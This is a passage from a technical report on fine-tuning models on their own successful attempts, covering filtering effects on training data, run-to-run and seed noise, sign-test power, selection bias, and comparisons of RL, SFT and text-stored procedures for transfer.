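Harder tasks may require more searching, which gives the agent more chances to name a path outside its working copy. The harness's limits on repetition and tool calls ended 43 of the 56 attempts in `exprcalc`, the highest share in any repository. The audit removed the smallest shares of successes from `ttlcache` and `tokenbucket`, the two repositories where these limits ended attempts least often.

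The `exprcalc` count is also the least reliable. Another pass with the same average success rate could easily yield one example or five instead of three, whereas the `ttlcache` count would change by only about a tenth.

A length limit can shift the mix of repositories in the training data again. From a larger pool of 262 successful attempts, Schröder removed the 130 that were too long for the trainer. If two repositories each supplied 50 successes, and the limit removed 20% from one and 80% from the other, 40 would remain from the first and 10 from the second.

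Splitting each trajectory into single-action records reduced the data loss to 30% (1,148 of 3,837 records). Each record contains the conversation up to that action, so the early actions of a long repair fit within the length limit and the late ones do not. The model is therefore trained more on how to start long repairs than on how to finish them.

These counts isolate the effect of filtering on the training set, because they compare the same attempts before and after each filter. They do not show how the new mixture affected transfer. Schröder planned to train a control model on trajectories regardless of whether they passed, but did not do so.

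### One model, several scores

Schröder tested one adapter three times on the same 46 development tasks, with the model always choosing its most probable token. It solved 30, 31 and 26 tasks. Even the runs with 30 and 31 successes had different outcomes on at least nine tasks.

These scores have a standard deviation of about 2.5 tasks, or 5.4 percentage points. The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard deviation of about 3.5 tasks. A lead of up to seven tasks is within the normal range for two tests of the same model.

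Part of the variation came from the server, which processed several requests together. With five or more, it switched to a different arithmetic routine that could slightly change the model's probabilities. One changed token can lead the agent to run a different command, which changes everything that follows. But even when the server handled one request at a time, the same adapter solved three of eight tasks on one run and five on the next, so there was another cause, which Schröder did not identify.

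Changing the random seed had a similar effect. In the small pilot of the 27B model, the unchanged base model attempted each task twice, with different seeds. Of the 13 families that could be compared, one run did better on one family, the other did better on three, and they tied on nine.

Hosted models' scores also vary between runs. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Trace Evolution Bench*, scored an unchanged DeepSeek v4 Pro four times on 40 coding tasks for each of three seeds. The gaps between the highest and lowest scores for the three seeds were 7.5, 5.0 and 12.5 points. On office tasks the gap reached 17.5 points, even with the temperature set to zero.

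They used these differences as a noise band for testing methods that rewrite an agent's instructions or notes. They subtracted the change in the unchanged model's score from each method's gain, and a method passed only if the remainder exceeded the band. Seven of nine runs passed on DeepSeek's coding tasks, but only three passed on two other models, and no method passed on every seed for all three models.

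This rule guards against mistaking a lucky final score for improvement, but a range based on four scores is uncertain. Subtracting the unchanged model's result also adds noise. One method started and finished with the same score, but its adjusted gain was 10 points because the unchanged model's score had fallen by 10. This gain was smaller than the 12.5-point band, so Li and colleagues did not count it as an improvement. Their experiments changed no weights and used no success filter, so they measure only the noise from testing.

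### One training set, several models

Two tests of the unchanged base model on Schröder's second Lua exam gave identical results, so differences between adapters should come from training rather than testing. To measure this training noise, he retrained four adapters, each on exactly the same data with a new random seed, and compared each retrained adapter with its original on 2,340 programs.

| Pair | Programs only the retrained adapter answered | Programs only the original answered |
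|---|---|---|
| First | 87 | 57 |
| Second | 70 | 56 |
| Third | 48 | 56 |
| Fourth | 35 | 55 |

Average accuracy was almost the same after retraining (16.9%) as before (16.7%). But the first retrained adapter would count as significantly better than its original in a test that assumes programs are independent (p = 0.0077). A significant difference between two adapters therefore does not show that one training recipe is better than another. These adapters were trained on the interpreter's answers to programs the model had failed, so the experiment measures general training noise and does not measure the effect of a success filter.

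The repair students' scores also varied. Two adapters trained only on the teacher's edits, with different seeds, solved 30 and 23 of 46 development tasks. Each adapter was tested only once, so some of the seven-task difference may be test noise. Even two training runs with the same data, program and seed produced adapters with different weights.

In *PARETORSI-GYM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that scores varied widely between repeats of an experiment where AI agents chose public datasets for supervised fine-tuning. For Qwen3-4B-Base, most scores had standard deviations of one to three points over three repeats, but these reached 5.6 in mathematics and 6.9 in programming.

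The programming result with the largest spread averaged 63.9%, slightly below the base model's 65.0%. With three repeats and a standard deviation of 6.9, a 95% interval extends about 17 points on either side of the average, so the result is compatible with a large gain or a large loss. Another agent's programming result rose by 6.9 points with a standard deviation of only 2.0, which is much better evidence of improvement.

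Differences in the data may account for part of this spread. When the same agent chose training data twice for the same base model, only 23% of the datasets it used in either run appeared in both. Wang and colleagues therefore measured more than the effect of the training seed. The data also came from public collections rather than from the model's own successes, so the spread does not isolate the effect of success filtering.

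### How many families does a test need?

The sign test treats each family as one toss of a fair coin, which the trained model wins if its success rate is higher than the base's. With ties left out, n families remain, and the one-sided p-value for w wins is

p = Σ C(n, k) / 2ⁿ, summed over k from w to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k families from n.

The edits-only student had 18 wins and 12 losses in the final repair test. Chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable nearly one time in five (p = 0.18).

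The test does not account for the size of each difference. A family where successes rose from zero to three out of three attempts counts the same as one where they rose from one to two.

The table shows how many wins the test requires at the 5% level. The last three columns give the chance of reaching that number if the trained model has a 60%, 70% or 80% chance of winning each untied family.

| Untied families | Wins needed | 60% | 70% | 80% |
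|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8% | 17% | 33% |
| 10 | 9 | 5% | 15% | 38% |
| 15 | 12 | 9% | 30% | 65% |
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 42% | 80% |
| 25 | 18 | 15% | 51% | 89% |
| 30 | 20 | 29% | 73% | 97% |

With four untied families, even four wins would not be significant at the 5% level. The developer would need roughly 160 untied families to have an 80% chance of detecting a model that wins 60% of the time. If about a third of families tied, as in the repair test, the developer would need about 245 families in total.

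More attempts per task can reduce noise in each family's score, which makes the better model more likely to score higher on that family. The extra attempts do not measure how training affects families outside the test.

Treating related tasks as independent can make a result look much stronger than it is. On the first Lua exam, one adapter answered 99 programs that the previous round's adapter had missed, and missed 55 that the previous one had answered. A test that treats all 889 programs as independent gives p = 0.00024, but the programs came from only 25 templates, and learning how one library function works can change many answers at once.

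Schröder therefore also calculated intervals clustered by template. Let dᵢ be 1 if only the newer adapter answers program i, −1 if only the older one does, and 0 otherwise. The average gain is d̄, and its standard error is

SE = (1/n) √[ G/(G − 1) × Σ over templates ( Σ (dᵢ − d̄) within the template )² ],

where n is the number of programs and G the number of templates. The formula adds up the deviations within each template before squaring them. If answers to the same template rise or fall together, their deviations reinforce one another and the interval widens. The adapter's gain was about five points, but its clustered 95% interval included zero.

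Variation between trained models can matter in the same way. Schröder trained adapters on equal amounts of Lua data collected in two different ways, and their average accuracy differed by 2.1 points. Resampling only the templates gave a 95% interval from 0.2 to 4.0 points, which doesn't account for the chance that training the models again would change the result. Resampling the trained models as well widened the interval to between −0.2 and 4.6 points, which includes zero.

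### Choosing after seeing the scores

The edits-only repair student looked better in development than in the final test. It won 22 development families and lost 11 (p = 0.040), but on the reserved families p was 0.18. Its average lead over the base model fell from 4.8 tasks to 3.0.

Schröder had chosen this student for its development score, and attributes part of its original lead to that choice. The best score is often partly due to luck. If three equally good adapters were each tested once, and each score had a standard deviation of 2.5 tasks, the best score would overstate that adapter's ability by about two tasks on average.

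However, the change in p-values exaggerates the difference between the two tests. The student won two-thirds of the untied families in development and three-fifths in the final test. With about 30 untied families in each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Stopping rules can also discard models because of noise. Schröder did not test the first two adapters trained on the 27B model's own repairs because a rule against memorisation had rejected them. In one run, the loss on a separate set of examples had risen only from 0.0829 to 0.0832. He concluded that noise this small could trigger the rule and replaced it for the next adapter.

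The choice of test questions distorted the results more on the first Lua exam, which consisted of programs the base model had failed. Each of the four first-round adapters gained between 82 and 121 correct answers on that exam and lost at most three, but almost none of this gain appeared on the second exam.

Excluding attempts after the test can reverse which model appears better. In one development test, the base model solved 21 of 46 tasks and a trained model solved 15. The audit then excluded 9 of the base model's attempts and 19 of the trained model's. On the 23 families where both still had a usable attempt, the trained model won five and lost three.

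Schröder responded by adding a second condition for release. A trained model must now solve at least as many of the assigned tasks as the model it replaces, with excluded attempts counted as failures. This prevents a model's result from improving just because its bad attempts were excluded.

The final repair test had the opposite imbalance, with 35 of the base model's attempts excluded and 10 of the student's. The student leads by 50% to 43% if every excluded attempt counts as a failure, but the base model leads by 69% to 57% if every one counts as a success. Neither assumption is realistic, but which model did better depends partly on how the developer treats these attempts. This instability comes from filtering the test attempts, not the training data.

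### Does a success filter make final scores more variable?

Scores can stay similar even when the training set changes. In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) filtered a model's own data heavily and found little variation between training seeds. Their model, Gemma 4 E2B, wrote both the questions and the answers. One filter kept a question only if the model gave the same answer on a fresh attempt and on a reworded version of the question. A second filter removed questions that the model already answered consistently.

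The standard deviation over three seeds was at most 1.2 points on each of the four benchmarks. The average score rose by 7.3 points when the model answered directly and by 4.6 when it reasoned first, so the gains were much larger than the spread.

Several features of the experiment probably helped. The model was trained by self-distillation, learning from a copy of itself that saw the proposed answers. The copy's weights were a running average of the model's weights, which smooths out the effect of individual batches. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, was 47.7% with this averaging, 38.1% without it, and 37.5% for the base model.

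The tests were also less noisy than tests of a coding agent. When the model answered directly, Sick and colleagues scored multiple-choice questions from the probabilities it gave to the options, so the score didn't depend on a long sequence of sampled actions that could go wrong.

Self-distillation also depended less than SFT on the filter being right. In a separate experiment, Sick and colleagues turned both filters off and deliberately made 75% of the proposed answers wrong. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points under self-distillation and by 5.7 under SFT on the same answers. RFT uses SFT, so changes in which errors pass the filter may affect it more than self-distillation.

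The filters raised average MMLU accuracy from 42.7% to 47.7%, but Sick and colleagues report the spread across random seeds only for the filtered version. Filtering could reduce variation by removing harmful examples that vary between runs, or increase it by leaving too few examples from difficult task families. The average gain does not show which effect is larger.

To find out, a developer would need to repeat the whole procedure with and without the success filter, drawing new samples each time and keeping the number of training examples equal. If the sources of noise are independent, the variance of the final score is roughly

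variance from the choice of examples + variance from training + variance from testing.

Retraining on one fixed set of examples and testing each model several times would make it possible to estimate the last two terms and subtract them. Three seeds would be far too few to compare the standard deviation with and without the filter. Under standard assumptions, detecting a doubling with 80% probability would require about 15 separately trained models with the filter and 15 without.

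## Do other ways of learning from the same tasks transfer further?

Other methods have much the same limit as SFT on successes when the training tasks are narrow. Reinforcement learning on one kind of laboratory task more than tripled a model's success on new tasks of that kind but did not improve its success on a second kind. Experiments have found wider transfer when the training and test tasks had more in common. None of the experiments here compares RFT with another method on equal terms.

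### Does reinforcement learning generalise where SFT memorises?

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues compared SFT with reinforcement learning on card games and navigation tasks. According to Lorup's summary, reinforcement learning generalised further than SFT to tasks unlike those in training.

Yue and colleagues raised a different doubt, about how much reinforcement learning adds to a model. In Schröder's summary, they found that it raised success when the model had few tries, but that the gains were limited by the base model's success over many tries. They also found that distillation from a teacher could introduce new patterns. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly makes the model more likely to do what it could already do occasionally, which is the sharpening that RFT also produces.

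Both findings can be true. A coding model that already runs the tests before some submissions gains no new ability by learning to run them before every one, but the habit could help it on many kinds of task.

Later experiments weakened the contrast between the two methods. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training on fresh successes alone caused as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning, and Ren and colleagues found that SFT transferred beyond mathematics once it ran long enough. RFT and reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward also share their first step, so any difference in transfer between them must come later, from the fresh samples or the training against failures.

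### Practising one kind of laboratory task

Lorup used reinforcement learning on two kinds of simulated laboratory task. In a replication task, the model receives a claimed treatment effect, the original data and a description of the experiment. It judges the claim, runs a follow-up experiment within a budget and makes a final decision. It must also work out what counts as one observation. For example, if the researchers treated whole cages, each cage is one observation, however many animals it holds. In a method-comparison task, the model chooses how many patient samples to measure with both a new method and a reference method, then decides whether the two are interchangeable.

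Two runs started from the 9B Qwen model used in the puzzle experiments, after a short round of SFT on its own replication episodes. One run practised only replication tasks, and the other replaced a third of them with method-comparison tasks. Each run had 16 updates, and each update used 24 new tasks with eight attempts per task. An attempt earned 1 if the verifier accepted it and 0 otherwise, and training used both successes and failures. Lorup tested both models on 30 replication tasks and 8 method-comparison tasks that neither run had practised, with eight attempts per task.

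| Updates | Replication, after replication only | Replication, after mixed practice | Method comparison, after replication only | Method comparison, after mixed practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.1% | 22.1% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| 8 | 57.9% | 50.8% | 17.2% | 21.9% |
| 12 | 64.6% | 64.6% | 14.1% | 35.9% |
| 16 | 72.1% | 58.3% | 12.5% | 32.8% |

The replication-only run gained 50 points on new replication tasks and lost 1.6 on method comparison. The 95% interval for the method-comparison change is −7.8 to 6.2 points, so any benefit there was probably no more than an eighth of the gain on replication. The starting model already solved some method-comparison tasks, so the test could have detected an improvement. Success on these tasks rose clearly only when Lorup added them to the practice.

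Mixing may have hurt performance on replication, where the mixed run finished 13.8 points lower. But the two runs were level after 12 updates, and Lorup trained each only once, so the later gap could be ordinary variation between checkpoints.

On a broader test of laboratory data analysis, the replication-only run made the model better at finishing its answers, just as the puzzle model had become better at writing valid replies. The average score rose from 50.1% to 60.5%, and the share of questions answered in the required format and within the token limit rose from 81.3% to 97.6%. Accuracy stayed at about 64% on the questions that the model had answered both before and after training.

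The 50-point gain is weak evidence that reinforcement learning beats expert iteration. Expert iteration gave the same 9B model much smaller gains on puzzles, but Lorup did not try it on the laboratory tasks, which may be easier to learn.

### Transfer that shrinks with distance

Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, found much wider transfer from reinforcement learning. They sampled planning problems, solved each with a conventional algorithm, and had a language model turn each problem into a scenario with tools. In a shopkeeper scenario, for instance, the agent might have to look up the demand for each product, and stock ordered early takes up space later. They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 2,200 such environments from three families: inventory control, vehicle routing and negotiation.

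The reward is a graded score,

score = (u − u₀) / (u* − u₀), limited to the range from 0 to 1,

where u is the value the agent achieved, u₀ the value of a simple default policy and u* the best possible value with full information. In one environment the default earns about 371 and the optimum 1,341, so an agent that earns 1,000 scores 0.65. A graded score lets the model learn from a task it never solves perfectly, as long as some attempts score better than others. A pass-or-fail filter would discard all of them.

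| Test environments | Gain in each family | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| New environments from the trained families | Inventory 0.46, routing 0.72, negotiation 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Related optimisation families | Knapsack 0.73, linear programming 0.52, quadratic programming 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Families with a different decision structure | Sequential stopping 0.42, sequential search 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Families with limited inspection | Facility location 0.26, two scheduling families 0.09 and 0.15 | 0.16 |

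The model gained as much on the related families as on the ones it had practised. Like inventory and routing, the related families require the agent to uncover hidden numbers and then plan over several periods in which early choices restrict later ones. Gains were smaller where that pattern changed, as in sequential stopping, where the agent sees options one at a time and can't return to one it has passed. The scoring explains part of the drop, because it compares the agent's result with the full-information optimum, which an agent that can inspect only some of the numbers may be unable to reach.

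Training does not seem to have taught the model much mathematics. When Shen and colleagues wrote out five of the optimisation families as ordinary problems, the base model scored 0.96. It scored 0.23 when it had to act step by step, even when it could see every number, and 0.20 when it also had to find the numbers. After training, the three scores were 0.99, 0.88 and 0.82. In one seven-period task, the base model spent 27 of its 29 budget units in the first three periods and scored 0, while the trained model planned all seven periods together and scored 1.

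This is close to what one would expect from Yue and colleagues' finding, as the model learned to reliably apply an ability it already had. The change was still large and useful, and it carried over to other benchmarks. In a simulated year of running online shops, the average final balance over five runs rose from 54,294 to 182,844.

The choice of practice tasks mattered even with the training method fixed. Shen and colleagues used the same algorithm and 34 updates to train another copy of the base model on 2,200 tasks from EnvScaler, an existing collection of simulated tool-use tasks.

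| Test | Base | Trained on EnvScaler | Trained on the new environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling, average of ten scores | 61.3 | 58.6 | 64.1 |
| Travel planning | 0.700 | 0.753 | 0.794 |
| Online shops, average final balance | 54,294 | 52,661 | 182,844 |

The EnvScaler tasks came from 51 generated programs and the new environments from only three mathematical families, so the number of families does not by itself predict transfer. The two counts measure different things, though, because each new environment also had its own scenario and tools. Shen and colleagues did not train a model only on its own successes, so their results do not show whether RFT on the same environments would have transferred as far.

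### SFT and reinforcement learning on the same unseen puzzles

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a direct comparison in *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to rewrite the harness of a second model, whose weights stayed fixed. The trained model reads the harness code and a report on the harness's performance, then proposes a change. A good change might let the second model run Python instead of doing arithmetic without a tool.

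Training began with supervised fine-tuning on 432 successful revisions from a 35-billion-parameter teacher. Reinforcement learning then continued from the fine-tuned model, with a reward based mainly on how well each revised harness performed. The test used 26 puzzle families, including sudoku and ciphers, that appeared in neither stage. A separate check on five unseen families counted revisions that failed to produce a usable harness or scored zero.

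| Model making the revisions | Average score, 26 unseen families | Failed or zero-scoring revisions, five unseen families |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 28.2% | 15 of 40 |
| After SFT on the teacher's revisions | 41.5% | 14 of 40 |
| After SFT and reinforcement learning | 52.8% | 3 of 40 |
| Teacher | 50.1% | Not reported |

SFT on successes did transfer here, by 13 points, and reinforcement learning added another 11. Reinforcement learning seems to have helped largely by making the model produce good revisions more reliably. Across 27 families, some of them used in training, it raised the average revision from 47% to 60%, but the best of eight revisions only from 75% to 81%.

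Reinforcement learning's lead also depended on the test. When Zhang and colleagues retested the two models on eleven families with reworded questions, the gap shrank from 16 points to 4. After five successive revisions, the models were level on questions in the standard format, at 69.8% and 69.9%, and 3.7 points apart on reworded ones. Those last tests included some families the models had been trained on, as well as families that Zhang and colleagues had chosen partly because reinforcement learning had beaten SFT on them earlier, which should have favoured reinforcement learning.

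The comparison does not isolate the training method. The SFT model learned from a teacher's outputs, while the other model had the same SFT and then trained further on its own revisions, including failed ones. A fair control would have continued SFT on the model's own successful revisions with the same amount of computation.

### Correct answers from outside the model

In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, as in RFT, the model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails. Schröder's training on the Lua interpreter's answers avoided this problem, and three rounds of it doubled accuracy on a fresh exam to 16.7%.

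The training objective explains why this works on tasks the model never solves. Suppose a program has one correct output, and the model gives it probability p. Under RFT, a correct output enters the training data in proportion to p, so the average push toward it is

p ∇log p.

When the interpreter supplies the output, the gradient per program is ∇log p. This is 1/p times the expected gradient when the model has to sample the correct output itself, or a thousand times as large at p = 0.001. Because a language model gives every possible output a nonzero probability, SFT can raise the probability of an answer that the model has never produced.

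Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts helped much less in Schröder's earlier series. The first round of reinforcement learning added between two and four correct answers on the first exam of 889 programs, while the first round with the interpreter's answers added at least 80. That exam exaggerated early gains, but both methods were tested on it. The two series also differed in other ways, and Schröder considers his reinforcement-learning runs too narrow to settle the general dispute.

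Most of the improvement probably came from the supplied answers rather than from repeating the process in rounds. Adapters trained on 2,100 programs collected from the base model all at once reached 14.6%, which is below the result with rounds, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The final adapters in both versions trained for 525 steps, but the version with rounds used another 300 steps to train the earlier models that wrote and selected later programs.

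Accuracy improved most on programs close to the training data. On separate test sets of simple generated programs and programs the base model had written, average accuracy rose from 45% to 67%, a gain of 23 points, compared with 8 on the fresh exam. The test sets and the exam all require the model to work out what a Lua program prints, so none of these results shows transfer to another kind of task.

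This method also needs a program that can produce the answer, and a test suite can't do that because it only checks answers. For a seeded fault, the original code is the answer, but the corrected line alone doesn't show an agent how to search an unfamiliar repository for the mistake. The model or a teacher still has to produce a successful trajectory to show that.

### Successes stored as text

A developer can also store successful methods as written instructions, without changing the model's weights. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe a service that does this, which their company, Zep AI, sells. It turns attempts verified by an outside check into step-by-step procedures that an agent can look up later.

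In the main tests, Claude Opus 5.5, the teacher, attempted every task. Three weaker models then attempted the same tasks with and without the procedures drawn from its attempts. On 97 banking tasks, the gain from the procedures depended heavily on how well the teacher had done.

| Teacher's successes in four attempts | Tasks | Average gain, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 40 | 17.0 | 11.6 to 22.3 |
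| One to three | 27 | 5.0 | −0.5 to 10.5 |
| None | 30 | 0.6 | −2.2 to 4.0 |

The success filter therefore has a similar effect when the lessons are text. A task with no successful attempt yields no procedure, and procedures from other tasks hardly helped. Even the 17-point gain was on tasks the teacher had already solved, the closest of the four distances, and it could come from recalling the solution.

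AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and web applications, includes three variants of each scenario. Scores rose by 5.9 to 22.2 points on tasks whose successful attempts had contributed to a procedure, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Scores on other variants of the same scenarios changed by −1.4 to 2.1 points, apart from one gain of 9.0. The models already solved most AppWorld tasks without help, which left little room for improvement.

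There is some evidence of wider benefit. On a set of business tasks, scores still rose by 2.0 to 5.6 points on those that the teacher had failed. Either the procedures from other tasks helped, or the longer prompt and the extra look-up tool did. In a separate experiment, Chalef and colleagues wrote procedures from some of these tasks and tested them on 152 others. Scores rose by 3.9 to 5.3 points for four combinations of model and setting, and the rest showed no clear change.

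One experiment used a model's own successes, which makes it the closest parallel to RFT. Qwen3-8B attempted 204 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text game, and the service turned its successes into 22 procedures. The test games used new rooms but the same six types of task. The procedures raised the success rate from 42.8% to 75.4% when every prompt contained the same worked example, but only from 74.6% to 82.8% when the prompt already contained an example of the right type. Much of the larger gain therefore came from instructions that an example of the right type could also have supplied.

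Chalef and colleagues compare these results with those of a published fine-tuning method that raised the same model from 62.9% to 76.6% on the same games. They had to rebuild that method's harness from its description, and the starting scores differ by up to 20 points, so the comparison cannot show that text works better than training the weights.

### Which comparisons hold data and computation equal?

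| Comparison | The same on both sides | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Lorup: replication only or mixed practice | Starting model, method, 384 tasks, 16 updates | A third of the tasks |
| Shen and colleagues: new environments or EnvScaler | Starting model, method, 2,200 tasks, 34 updates | The tasks and how they are scored |
| Schröder: three rounds or one collection | Base model, 2,100 programs, length of the final training | The models that chose the programs, 300 earlier training steps |
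| Zhang and colleagues: SFT or SFT with reinforcement learning | Original base model, test puzzles | Source of the outputs, practice tasks, total training |
| Chalef and colleagues: text or fine-tuning | Model, test games | Harness, starting score, practice data |

The comparisons by Lorup and by Shen and colleagues come closest to using equal data and computation. Both used the same number of tasks and updates in each condition, but the length of the attempts could differ. Because both used only reinforcement learning, they show that the choice of practice tasks affects transfer, but they do not show whether RFT would have transferred less.

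To find out, a developer would train two copies of a model on the same task families, sampling new attempts from each copy at every update. One copy would train only on its successes, and the other on both its successes and its failures. The developer would then test both copies on task families that neither was trained on, and repeat the comparison with several training seeds.

Even this test could not equalise both the number of attempts and the amount of training text. In the first update of Lorup's replication-only run, about a fifth of the 192 attempts succeeded, so a success filter would have left fewer than 40 to train on. With equal attempts, the copy that also uses failures would train on far more text, and to train on the same amount, the copy that keeps only successes would have to make about five times as many attempts at first. The developer would need to report results for both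 comparisons, because sampling and training take different amounts of compute.
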